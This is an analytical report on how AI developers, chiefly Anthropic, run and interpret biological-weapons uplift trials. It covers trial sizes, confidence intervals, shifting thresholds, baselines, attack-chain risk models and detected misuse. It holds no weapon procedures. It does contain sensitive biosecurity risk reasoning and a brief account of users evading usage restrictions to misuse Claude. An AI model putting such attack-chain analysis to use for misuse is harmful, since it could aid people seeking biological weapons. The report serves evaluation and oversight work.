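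METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model in between. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest finding out where models help people in the laboratory, then building tests around those points. Either plan would need several trials to show which test scores predict success in the laboratory. The one large trial so far found a much smaller benefit than forecasters expected, but a single comparison cannot show how laboratory success rises with test scores.

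The proposal also allows for some models to be in use for months before a trial's results are available. METR thinks this may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can strengthen its safeguards later. It recommends preparing the stronger safeguards in advance, because they take months to develop. For an open-weight model, the results would have to be available before release to be as useful.

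## Why a result close to a threshold is hard to read

Laboratory trials take so long that a developer who needs an answer before release usually has to rely on a desk trial. Anthropic ran one for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and the result was slightly below the company's threshold for acceptable risk. Because Anthropic published the scores and thresholds, outsiders can work out how much the trial could have shown.

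### The Opus 4 planning trial

Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. Two other groups also had Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, with the safeguards removed, and could use extended thinking and Claude's research tools. The participants came from two outside companies, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

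| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Uplift here is a group's average score divided by the control group's. Anthropic's analysis of possible attacks suggested that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable, while uplift of 5 times or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would add significant risk. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the lower threshold, but that Opus 4 was so close that the company could not rule out that the model exceeded it. This was one reason Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

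Every plan contained at least one critical failure, including those written with Opus 4. If Anthropic had counted only sound plans, all three groups would have scored zero. But nine people are too few to show that sound plans are rare. Even if 28% of such people could write one with Opus 4, a group of nine would produce none about 5% of the time. The average score is more sensitive because it also reflects progress towards a sound plan. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that the groups with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than the control group.

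### How uncertain the 2.53 is

Anthropic did not publish a confidence interval for the uplift, but the scores allow a rough one. Uplift is a ratio, so the calculation is easier with its logarithm. For two groups with averages m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and n people each, the standard error of the logarithm is about

√[((s₁/m₁)² + (s₂/m₂)²) / n]

Suppose that each group had nine people and that the ± figures are standard deviations. The interval then follows in four steps:

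- For the control group, 13/25 is 0.52, and its square is 0.270.
- For the Opus 4 group, 13/63 is 0.206, and its square is 0.043.
- The sum divided by nine is 0.035, and the square root of this is 0.186.
- A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or 0.365 on the log scale, which means dividing and multiplying 2.53 by about 1.44.

The result is an interval from about 1.75 to 3.6, but this depends heavily on what the ± means, and Anthropic did not define it in its account of the trial.

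| Meaning of ± | 95% interval for Opus 4 | 95% interval for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of people's scores | 1.75 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.95 to 3.0 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.5 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The last row, which treats the 13 points as a standard error, is unlikely to be right. With nine people, that would mean a standard deviation of 39 points. If scores run from 0 to 100%, a control group averaging 25% could have that spread only if nearly everyone scored close to zero or close to full marks. Nobody is likely to have earned full marks, because every plan had a critical failure. The other two meanings are plausible.

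All three intervals for Opus 4 contain 2.8, so Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as a pass. Anthropic's confidence about Sonnet 4 is easier to defend if the ± figures are standard deviations, because the interval then ends well below 2.8. These intervals are slightly too narrow because the calculation treats the standard deviations as known, when Anthropic estimated them from only a few people.

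Most of the uncertainty, about 86% of the variance in the calculation above, comes from the control group, whose low average makes each point of error matter more. If one of nine control participants had scored 22 or 23 points lower, the group's average would have fallen to 22.5% and Opus 4's uplift would have been 2.8.

The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the grading. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 times, but the figure was 1.53 under Deloitte's later, updated rubric. That difference is about twice the gap between Opus 4's 2.53 and the threshold of 2.8, which did not change with the rubric. A numerical threshold is only meaningful with the rubric it was meant for.

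### A line out of reach

A control score of 25% also limits how large the uplift can be. If the maximum score is 100%, even a perfect plan from every participant would give an uplift of only 4 times, below the 5-times threshold. Ho and Berg pointed out soon after the release that an uplift of 5 times would require a score of 125%. They added that Anthropic had not stated the range of possible scores, so the scale might extend beyond 100%.

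Whether a model could reach the alternative line depends on what Anthropic meant by a "raw uplift" of 0.8. This may have meant an average score of 80% in the group using the model. For the Sonnet 3.7 trial, Anthropic had decided in advance that an 80% average would indicate the lower threshold. If so, the group using Opus 4 scored 17 percentage points below the line, and a better model could reach it.

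"Raw uplift" more naturally suggests a difference between two scores, so 0.8 would mean a gain of 80 percentage points. On that reading, the model group would have needed to score 105%, because the control group scored 25%. It could not have reached either line, and the trial could only have ended in "acceptable" or "unclear". The earlier card makes it more likely that 0.8 means an average score of 80%, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

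The two thresholds for significant risk, an average score of 80% and a score 5 times the control group's, don't match. If the control group scores 25%, a score of 80% is only 3.2 times as high. The thresholds would match only if the control group scored 16%. A developer could avoid this by calculating both thresholds from the control score it expects and checking that a model could reach them.

A developer could also measure uplift on a scale without a ceiling, such as the odds ratio. People with Opus 4 earned 63% of the marks and missed 37%, so their odds of earning a mark were 63/37, or 1.70. The control group's odds were 0.33. The odds ratio is therefore about 5.1, twice the uplift that Anthropic reported from the same scores. Anthropic chose its threshold of 5 for a ratio of scores, so this result does not put Opus 4 over it. A developer that switched to odds ratios would have to set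 new thresholds.

Anthropic originally derived its thresholds for a "real-world" trial, and it described applying similar ones to a desk trial as conservative. That is true if a model helps people more on paper than in practice. But a desk trial can also understate the relative increase, because scores cannot exceed 100%. A score that starts at 25% can at most quadruple, even if the real chance of success rises fivefold, from 1% to 5%.

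### "No significant difference" and "below the threshold"

Researchers usually test whether a trial's result is compatible with no effect, which in this trial would be an uplift of 1. A developer with a threshold of 2.8 needs to know whether the result is compatible with an uplift of 2.8 or more. The answers to these two questions can differ.

| Trial | 95% interval for uplift | Shows some uplift? | Shows uplift below 2.8? |
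|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, if ± is a standard deviation | 1.2 to 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4, if ± is a standard deviation | 1.75 to 3.6 | Yes | No |
| Active Site's laboratory trial, core tasks | 0.24 to 2.62 | No | Yes |
| An invented small trial | 0.5 to 4.5 | No | No |

The Active Site trial found no significant difference, but the upper end of its interval is below 2.8, so it gives better evidence against an uplift of that size than the Opus 4 trial does. However, it measured a different kind of success and combined several developers' models, and its interval is rough because only nine people succeeded. The invented trial also found no significant difference, but its result would be compatible with anything from a halving of scores to an uplift well over the threshold. A developer should therefore not use "no significant difference" as evidence of safety without giving the interval.

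Anthropic described a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people attempted basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no evidence of uplift, but it did not take this as reassurance because the trial was tiny and everyone did surprisingly well, which left little for a model to improve.

A test against a stated margin directly addresses the relevant question, which is whether the true uplift is below the largest uplift the researchers would accept, here 2.8. They first assume that the true uplift is at least 2.8, and reject that assumption only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below 2.8. Medical researchers use the same approach, called a non-inferiority trial, to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one.

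A developer that recruits few people and measures badly will probably find no significant difference with an ordinary test, which can look like good news. The same trial would fail to clear the model under a margin test, so the developer has a reason to run a better one.

A margin test would also have shown the Opus 4 trial's limits before it began. The usual standard for such a test allows a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model whose uplift is exactly 2.8. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a trial with nine people per group could meet this standard only if the measured uplift was below about 2.0, or an average score of about 51%. To show with the same confidence that uplift was above 2.8, the measured uplift would have had to be at least about 3.8, or an average score of 94%. Any average score between 51% and 94% would have been inconclusive.

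Amazon's ten-point minimum comes closest to a stated margin, but Gupta and colleagues compared only the measured gain with it, so a true gain of six points could count as meeting the minimum if chance raised the measurement to eleven. The rank-based tests they used also give a p-value but no interval for the size of the gain, so a reader cannot tell from a negative result how much uplift remains possible.

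*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that system cards give the scores of people alone, the model alone and people with the model, with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, says developers should make clear what their trials are large enough to show. Anthropic published more than most developers, but a confidence interval and a definition of the ± would have let readers see how inconclusive the result was.

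### Why more people are needed near the line

The number of people that a margin test needs depends mainly on the distance between the true uplift and the margin. For a true uplift R and a margin of 2.8, the number per group is about

n = 6.18 × [(s₁/m₁)² + (s₂/m₂)²] / [ln(2.8/R)]²

With the factor of 6.18, the test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is exactly at the margin, and an 80% chance of clearing one whose true uplift is R. The factor is (1.645 + 0.842)², where 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to those two chances. The distance to the margin is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people the test needs.

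The table uses the control group's average of 25% and a standard deviation of 13 points in both groups. The model group's average is 25% multiplied by R.

| True uplift | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 |
| 2.0 | 19 |
| 2.25 | 42 |
| 2.5 | About 150 |
| 2.7 | About 1,440 |

For an uplift of 2.5, for example, the model group would average 62.5%. The bracket in the formula is then 0.270 + 0.043, or 0.314. The logarithm of 2.8/2.5 is 0.113, and its square is 0.0128. Multiplying 6.18 by 0.314 and dividing by 0.0128 gives 151.

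Anthropic's groups were therefore a sensible size for testing Sonnet 4, but not for Opus 4. If Sonnet 4's true uplift was 1.7, a trial with nine people per group had about an 80% chance of showing that it was below 2.8. If Opus 4's was 2.5, the same trial had only about a 15% chance, because 2.5 is closer to 2.8.

These figures are low estimates. If the ± figures are half-widths of 95% intervals, people's scores varied more than assumed here, and every number in the table would be about 2.3 times as large. The 150 per group for a true uplift of 2.5 would become roughly 350. A stricter standard of proof would also raise the numbers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims. Using that level for the claim that a model is below the margin would raise the 150 to about 285. Using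 it only for the claim that a model gives uplift would make uplift harder to establish, so a developer has to decide which claim needs the stronger proof.

Few trials are this large. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies in biology, software and other fields. The median study had 110 participants. With two equal groups and the spread of scores assumed above, a trial of that size could usually show that uplift was below 2.8 if the true value was 2.3, but not if it was 2.5.

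A trial would need fewer people if it put more of them in the control group, where most of the uncertainty comes from. At a true uplift of 2.5, the best split is about five control participants for every two with the model, which would reduce the total from about 300 people to 255. A developer could also compare several models with one large control group, as Anthropic did with a small one, provided that the rubric, the task and the internet have not changed much between tests.

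Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. One reason is that a model just below the threshold requires a trial many times larger than a model well below it, and no trial is large enough for a model exactly on the threshold.

Adding more people would not correct a bias either. If Deloitte's rubric gave too much credit for detail, or the volunteers were unlike real attackers, a trial with 1,440 people per group would still measure the wrong quantity, only more precisely. Once the groups are large enough that chance causes less error than these biases, money is better spent on improving the rubric and the choice of participants. Near the threshold, a developer might learn more from studying which critical failures remained, and whether a slightly better model would remove them, than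 from adding another hundred volunteers.

### Compared with what?

Even if evaluators could measure people's scores exactly, they would still have to choose a baseline for comparison. Anthropic wrote that it measures success relative to tools available in 2023, but its control group used the internet as it was in 2025. Earlier conditions are hard to recreate because search engines now add AI-written answers, websites contain AI-written text, and many volunteers have already learned from chatbots. Paskov and colleagues found that changing baselines and changing skill with AI were recurring problems for the researchers they interviewed.

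The Opus 4 trial can show how much the choice matters, because Sonnet 4 was tested on the same task. Two of the baseline scores below are measured and two are invented.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Uplift from Opus 4 | Compared with 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker tools from an earlier year | 20% (invented) | 3.15 times | Above |
| Internet in 2025 | 25% | 2.5 times | Just below |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.5 times | Well below |
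| Internet and a strong open-weight model | 50% (invented) | 1.3 times | Well below |

When its uplift is measured against Sonnet 4, Opus 4 is no longer a borderline case. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% interval for that uplift runs from about 1.2 to 1.9. Opus 4 and its users are the same in each row, and only the alternative it is compared with changes.

The comparison with Sonnet 4 is somewhat artificial, because people in the trial used it without safeguards, while the public version refuses some requests. An open-weight model, whose refusals an attacker can remove, is a more realistic baseline. Meta and Reflection both used open-weight models for this purpose.

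A stronger baseline also lowers the highest uplift a trial can show. Once the control group scores more than about 36%, even a perfect score is less than 2.8 times the control group's, so every model passes. A developer could reach this point without noticing if it ran the same trial each year while the tools available to its control group improved. The small gains that a moving baseline hides can also compound quickly. If four releases each gave 1.5 times the uplift of the last, together they would give about 5 times.

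Anthropic defended using the internet as the baseline by arguing that a model should be compared with the most easily accessible alternative. That was reasonable for measuring what chatbots add to ordinary searching. But for many people the most accessible alternative is now another chatbot, so the internet is harder to defend as a description of what they would otherwise use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* observes that many capability thresholds don't specify whether the person in the baseline already has AI help.

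The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether one release would make an attack more likely should compare it with the best tools an attacker could already get, including open-weight models. A government deciding how much to spend on defences needs a baseline without AI, because it needs to know how much AI has added in total. Anthropic's fixed baseline year suits the second purpose better, because a new model's help still counts even if models released since that year already offered the same help.

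It is also becoming harder to keep a control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants may use commercial chatbots after hours, and suggests blocking some search engines and websites. In a group of nine, one person doing this could change the conclusion. Suppose one of Anthropic's control participants had secretly used a model as good as Opus 4 and scored 63%. The other eight would then have averaged about 20%, and Opus 4's uplift over them would have been 3.1 times, above the threshold for acceptable risk. There is no sign that this happened, but participants in a two-day trial could use a chatbot at home in the evening.

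A trial with three groups would serve both decisions. One group would have only the internet, with AI tools blocked, another would also have the best open-weight model, and the third would have the new model. The developer could set a separate margin for each of the two baselines before seeing the scores. It could then report the new model's uplift over each baseline, each with an interval.

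## From test scores to real-world risk

Even if a trial were large enough to show that a model improves novices' written plans by exactly 2.5 times, nobody could yet say how much more likely an attack had become. Every assessment has to estimate the chance of harm from a score, and no experiment covers that step. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, calls the risk from end to end "really hard to test", so assessors rely on snapshots of parts of the process. They estimate the rest from specialists' judgement, risk models that combine the chances of separate steps, and the record of past attacks and attempted misuse.

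### Three days of questioning

Anthropic had Deloitte staff with extensive biosecurity experience question Claude Opus 4 over three days, an exercise known as expert red-teaming. They tried various scenarios on both helpful-only and standard versions to find where the model would fail an attacker. Anthropic set no score to judge the model against. The staff wrote a detailed report on whether releasing it without the stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm.

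The specialists noted that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process. Sonnet 4 had improved in places, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have prevented success for "many actors". The specialists did not estimate how many actors would have succeeded despite these errors.

In red-teaming, a specialist can follow up a strange answer, which a fixed test cannot do, and can report a danger that no test question covers. Gupta and colleagues value red-teaming for this reason, and because a single example can prove that a dangerous capability exists. But an example doesn't show how often a novice would get the same help, because the specialist knows what to ask and notices when the answer is wrong. Red-teaming also has no control group, so a finding of "increased risk" depends on the specialist's judgment of what people could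 have found without the model.

Without a fixed threshold, two careful teams could read the same conversations and disagree about what counts as a meaningful increase. Anthropic also could not have said in advance which findings would change its decision.

The report and Anthropic's desk trial both found that Opus 4 was more helpful than Sonnet 4 and that serious errors remained. But Deloitte also graded the plans in that trial and wrote the 33 weapons-knowledge questions. If its staff were wrong about what usually stops an attacker, all three results could contain the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if separate teams had produced them.

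Expert judgement fits the laboratory evidence less well. The virologists who forecast the Active Site trial greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their estimate of the models' relative benefit was close. If this pattern holds generally, a red team's ranking of two models is more reliable than its estimate of how likely a novice is to succeed.

### A chain of steps

Risk models try to make such judgements explicit. Anterola and colleagues write the risk as

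Risk = N × P × H

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the expected harm from a success. An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of completing one step given that all earlier steps have succeeded, which makes the formula exact. Anterola and colleagues give no figures for N or H in biology.

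The table shows how an abstract chain of ten steps behaves.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| 80% at all ten | 11% |
| 90% at all ten | 35% |
| 90% at nine, 5% at one | 2% |
| 100% at nine, 5% at one | 5% |
| 90% at nine, 25% at one | 10% |

If no step is especially hard, a little help at every step adds up. Raising the chance of success at each step from 80% to 90% triples the overall chance. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar argument about ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins. It concludes that ESM3 could make four of seven steps easier, and cites a mathematical result by Sandberg and Nelson (2020) that easing several steps in effect shortens the chain. The paper argues against the view that a tool matters only if it affects the chain by itself.

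The conclusion changes if one of the ten steps is very hard, succeeding 5% of the time while the others succeed 90% of the time. Perfect help with the other nine steps raises the overall chance of success only from 2% to 5%, while raising the hard step to 25% brings it to about 10%. Because the probabilities are multiplied, the same proportional gain has the same effect at any step. But a step that already succeeds 90% of the time can improve by only a ninth, whereas one that succeeds 5% of the time could improve twentyfold.

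The verdict on a model therefore depends largely on whether it helps with the hardest step. Anterola and colleagues think that even a great deal of help with information may not raise the overall chance of success much while the physical bottlenecks remain. They add that laboratory automation could turn some physical barriers into informational ones, which models are better able to remove. The group using Opus 4 averaged 63% on the written plan, but that average doesn't show whether the marks came from the easy parts or the hard ones.

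Repeated attempts can also weaken a bottleneck. If a step has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts give someone a 40% chance of getting past it, which raises the chance of completing the whole chain from 2% to 16%. One person's attempts are rarely independent, though, because whatever caused the first failure may cause the next. Participants in the Active Site trial could repeat their tasks as often as they liked within eight weeks, and most never completed the sequence.

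The number of people who try matters as much as their chance of success. If each attempt has a 2% chance, five attempts give a 10% chance that at least one succeeds, and a hundred attempts give 87%. A model could increase the number of attempts without raising each attempt's chance of success, for example by making an attack look easier than it is. Novices in the question trial by Zhang and colleagues became more confident with models, often wrongly. Guerra lists motivation among the things a model might affect, but trials with volunteers told to play an attacker cannot measure it.

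### Where the numbers come from

Estimating the probabilities is harder than multiplying them. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) breaks a model's written instructions into steps, predicts each step's chance of success from the 20 most similar examples in its data, and multiplies the results. The paper names estimating these chances as a key challenge. For the number of attempts, it uses the 30 mass murders recorded in 2017, although not everyone willing to kill many people would try to do it with a biological weapon.

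MOCET also treats the steps as independent, and the Active Site results show how far off that assumption can be. In the internet-only group, 55.3%, 18% and 12% of people passed the three core tasks, respectively. Multiplying these rates predicts that about 1.2% of the group, or roughly one person, would pass all three, but five people (6.6%) did. Those who passed one task were more likely to pass the others, probably because some novices are more able or more persistent. Multiplying average pass rates would have understated the chance of success more than fivefold, and would not account for the unusually capable people who matter most.

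Amazon's graders avoided part of this problem by rating each stage of a plan as if every earlier stage had succeeded, as the exact formula requires. They also rated the plan as a whole. Comparing that rating with the product of the stage ratings would be an easy way to check whether the graders were consistent.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a fuller procedure. Analysts first estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then ask experts how a given benchmark score would change each part of the estimate, such as the number of attackers or the chance of completing a step. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total risk. The result shows how uncertain the experts are, and critics can see which assumptions to challenge. But converting a test score into a probability still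 depends on expert judgement.

Small errors in that judgement multiply. An expert who is unsure whether each of ten steps has an 80% or a 90% chance of success is unsure whether the whole chain succeeds 11% or 35% of the time. Some errors will cancel out if they are unrelated, but not if the expert is too optimistic about novices at every step.

Ho and Berg objected that readers could not tell how Anthropic arrived at its uplift limits of 2.8 and 5 times. Publishing all the inputs to its threat analysis might help an attacker. Publishing only the number of steps, the range of estimates and the assumed number of attempts would probably reveal little, and outsiders could then test how easily the limits change under different assumptions.

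### The dispute over tacit knowledge

If the hardest step requires physical skill gained through practice, written advice may not help much with it. Much of the disagreement about risk is therefore about tacit knowledge. Ho and Berg separate out "somatic" tacit knowledge, the physical skill that comes from doing experiments. The rest is know-how that someone could explain if asked but that nobody has written down.

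Written tests can measure only the second kind. OpenAI made an unpublished multiple-choice test of it with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some questions cover facts that a person would learn only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Others have answers known only to people who have tried a procedure themselves. In August 2025, every model OpenAI compared scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among experts with PhDs, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

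So models have a good deal of unwritten know-how. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that they can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, and reports that some experts think this has made weapons development somewhat easier. Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that models may be lowering one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. But participants in their trial did no physical work, so it is evidence only about knowledge that can be put into words.

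Sceptics reply that people get stuck on the physical work rather than on written information. Norwood (2025), whom Ho and Berg quote, argues that a design must be tested repeatedly in the real world, and calls the move to physical work "a significant pinch point". The lack of a clear benefit in the Active Site trial fits this view.

There is also evidence on the other side. Ho and Berg found that expert virologists do not seem to treat physical skill as much more important than other barriers. After its eight-person laboratory pilot, Anthropic suggested that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many have claimed, because even the people without Claude did well. But the pilot's tasks were too easy for this result to be strong evidence about difficult work.

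A laboratory trial could partly settle this by adding a third group that can phone an experienced biologist. If this group also failed, a lack of hands-on skill would be the main barrier, and better models would probably not help much. If it succeeded, the weak point in the earlier trial was the quality of the advice, which newer models might improve.

### Would the tests convince a sceptic?

Ho and Berg wrote their critique for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, a few weeks after the release of Opus 4. They examined the biological tests of eight AI companies and concluded that the tests did not fully address the main reasons for doubting that models could help amateurs. Besides physical skill, the tests barely covered access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to get without attracting attention.

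They also answered the objection about laboratories, saying that many people already have access to one and that a laboratory may not be necessary at all. Three months later, Anthropic answered similar objections and added that biotechnology had become cheaper and easier to obtain, so materials were less of an obstacle than before.

The first reply is weaker than it looks for the lower threshold. People with access to a good laboratory usually have the training to use it, so they need less help from a model. The novices the threshold describes mostly lack access. A model helps most when someone has the equipment but not the knowledge, and nobody has published an estimate of how many such people there are. Laboratory trials do not test whether novices could get the equipment, because the trials supply it. Ho and Berg warned that such trials could overstate uplift for this reason, or understate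 it because real attackers may have more time and determination than participants.

Ho and Berg also questioned how far developers' own tests can be trusted. Developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings extra work and restrictions. Coverage also varied, with Anthropic describing ten biological tests for Opus 4 and OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg knew of no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Outsiders could not tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial, although it was about as capable overall as Opus 4. Ho and Berg would put more trust in tests run by government institutes and independent research groups.

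Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger safeguards, because the tests made it plausible that models enable amateurs to make weapons, though they were not strong evidence of it, and better tests were not available. Whether this follows depends on who bears the burden of proof. Zhang and colleagues think developers and governments must either show that models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger safeguards. Someone who thinks the burden lies with those who claim a danger could accept all of Ho and Berg's findings and still conclude that the safeguards were premature.

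### What past attacks can tell

Sceptics can also point out that biological attacks are very rare. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, in 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use a biological weapon.

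This is good evidence that few trained biologists want to carry out an attack, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if many more people had the skills. Suppose, as an invented example, that one person in a million would use such a weapon if able to. Among 300,000 trained people, the expected number of attackers is 0.3, so a record with none would be unsurprising. If a technology gave the same ability to 100 million people, the expected number would be 100. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has this kind of change in mind when he warns about malicious but otherwise average people. No current trial shows a model having an effect close to that size, but the historical record could not rule one out.

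A period without a major attack after a model's release is also weak evidence that the model added little risk. If a model raised the yearly chance of a major attack from 1% to 5%, the chance of a year without one would fall only from 99% to 95%. It would take about 73 years without an attack to favour the 1% figure over the 5% figure by twenty to one.

Amazon used history more narrowly, to set the cut-offs for its participants' plans. The cut-offs for mass casualties were hard to set because none of the 89 recorded biological plots had caused 100 or more casualties. Four had caused at least ten, so Gupta and colleagues set the biological cut-off at 4%. They used 2% for radiological weapons because one of 42 plots had caused 50 casualties.

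These cut-offs are based on very few events. With no cases in 42 plots, a true rate of almost 7% is still statistically plausible. For this use, the cut-offs probably err on the side of caution, since a cut-off that is too low flags more plans as dangerous.

The chemical results are harder to reconcile with the historical record. Of 387 recorded chemical plots, 214 led to the use of an agent and 11 caused at least 100 casualties, so about one use in twenty had that effect. Amazon's technical experts gave the chemical plans written with the model an 11% chance of delivery and also an 11% chance of mass casualties, which implies that nearly every delivery would cause mass casualties. Compared with past plots, the plans were rated far less likely to deliver a weapon but almost four times as likely to cause mass casualties. This may be because Amazon's scenario called for at least 100 casualties,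 while many past plotters may have intended fewer. The experts may also have been too pessimistic about the consequences. Because the record can't be used to tell which explanation is right, it works better as a rough check on the graders than as a dividing line between safe and dangerous models.

### Misuse that developers detect

Developers can also look for people trying to misuse their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases of biological research that could have contributed to weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had published evidence of this kind before. In all five cases, the users had got round Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use Claude, and the company banned their accounts.

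The cases are hard to interpret because the research was dual-use, meaning the same results could lead to a treatment or a weapon. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that researchers linked to such states want to use its models, not of an imminent threat.

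A small number of detected cases doesn't show that misuse is rare. If a company has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, it will miss all of the first ten 35% of the time. The most capable attackers are probably the least likely to be detected, since Anthropic observes that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often not very sophisticated. A company also sees only activity on its own service, so it can't detect misuse by someone running an open-weight model at home.

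New models are the hardest to judge this way. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos, its strongest classes of model. This could be because their safeguards work, but the public also has no access to the Mythos models, Fable's safeguards block much dual-use biology, and users may have hidden their purpose better. A developer would see the same lack of recorded misuse whether such a model was harmless or dangerous but well protected.

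The detected cases involve trained scientists, so they neither support nor contradict the trials with novices. They show that some experts value the models enough to go to some trouble to use them, but they provide little evidence of how much the models help. In one case, Anthropic judged that its older models had given mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning.

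## Help to experts and states: the higher threshold

The scientists in the misuse cases Anthropic detected were already trained, so trials with novices are a poor guide to what a model could do for them. The higher threshold covers state programmes as well as scientists like these. In its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic described crossing this threshold as raising a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one.

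Recruiting for a test at this level is difficult. Thousands of students can take part in a trial with novices, but few people have worked on such weapons, and many of those who have may not be free to discuss it. Anthropic has mostly recruited biologists with PhDs and no weapons background. They work for a few days, often alone, while a state's scientists could have colleagues, a laboratory and years to work.

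There is also no agreed measure of novelty. Graders can check a plan for a known weapon against the published record, but they have no such reference for a new idea, and nobody is allowed to build the weapon to test it. An idea can also look original simply because specialists have already dismissed it.

Uplift depends on what a programme can do without the model, and that baseline is usually secret as well. A model that can do a rare specialist's work might transform a programme that lacks one but add almost nothing to a programme that already employs one. Anthropic wrote that restrictions on information left it with a limited understanding of the actors, the abilities that matter, and how those abilities translate into risk.

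### The virology protocol trials

Anthropic relied heavily on a written test to assess Opus 4.5, in which biologists with PhDs had four days to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Deloitte designed the trial and a rubric with 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably make a protocol unworkable. Anthropic decided in advance that it would treat either of two results as a warning sign. People using the model would have to average more than twice the control group's score, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures per protocol.

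People with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical failures and a score of 66.8%, which was 1.97 times the control group's score. In earlier rounds, the ratio was 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 1.82 for Opus 4. Opus 4.5's ratio was just under the first warning line of 2. It implies that the control group averaged about 34%. If one of the eleven people in that group had scored six points lower, the ratio would have reached 2.

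The ratios also make the step from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 look small. Participants in the Opus 4 trial had two days, compared with four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and the control group scored lower. Opus 4 raised the average score by about 22 percentage points over its control group, and Opus 4.5 raised it by about 33, nearly 50% more.

Three months later, in its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the Opus 4.5 group's average as 61% and its critical failures as 5.6. The average had moved by nearly six times the distance between the original score and the warning line. The new figure is lower, so it does not make Opus 4.5 look more dangerous, but a one-point margin is not meaningful if a group's average can move by six points after the trial.

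The published evidence was therefore too weak to conclude confidently that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold. The trial tested only writing, which Anthropic acknowledged may be a poor guide to laboratory work, and the result was almost at the cutoff. A reader could still agree with Anthropic by assuming that Opus 4.5 was a modest step beyond earlier, weaker models. That assumption may well be right, but the trial did not test it.

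Outside reviewers with access to the full results could settle some of this. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and other parts of the government spent a week testing Opus 4.6. Anthropic described what the centre examined but did not report its findings.

### A warning line that moved

In February 2026 Anthropic lowered the second warning line from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, which makes the warning harder for a model to set off. It had consulted experts and thought the new line better represented the obstacles to turning a complex protocol into physical work. It did not mention the other line, twice the control group's score, when it described the change.

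| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Critical failures, out of 18 | Warning line at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 | Under 4.5 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | Under 1.8 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | Under 1.8 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 | Under 1.8 |

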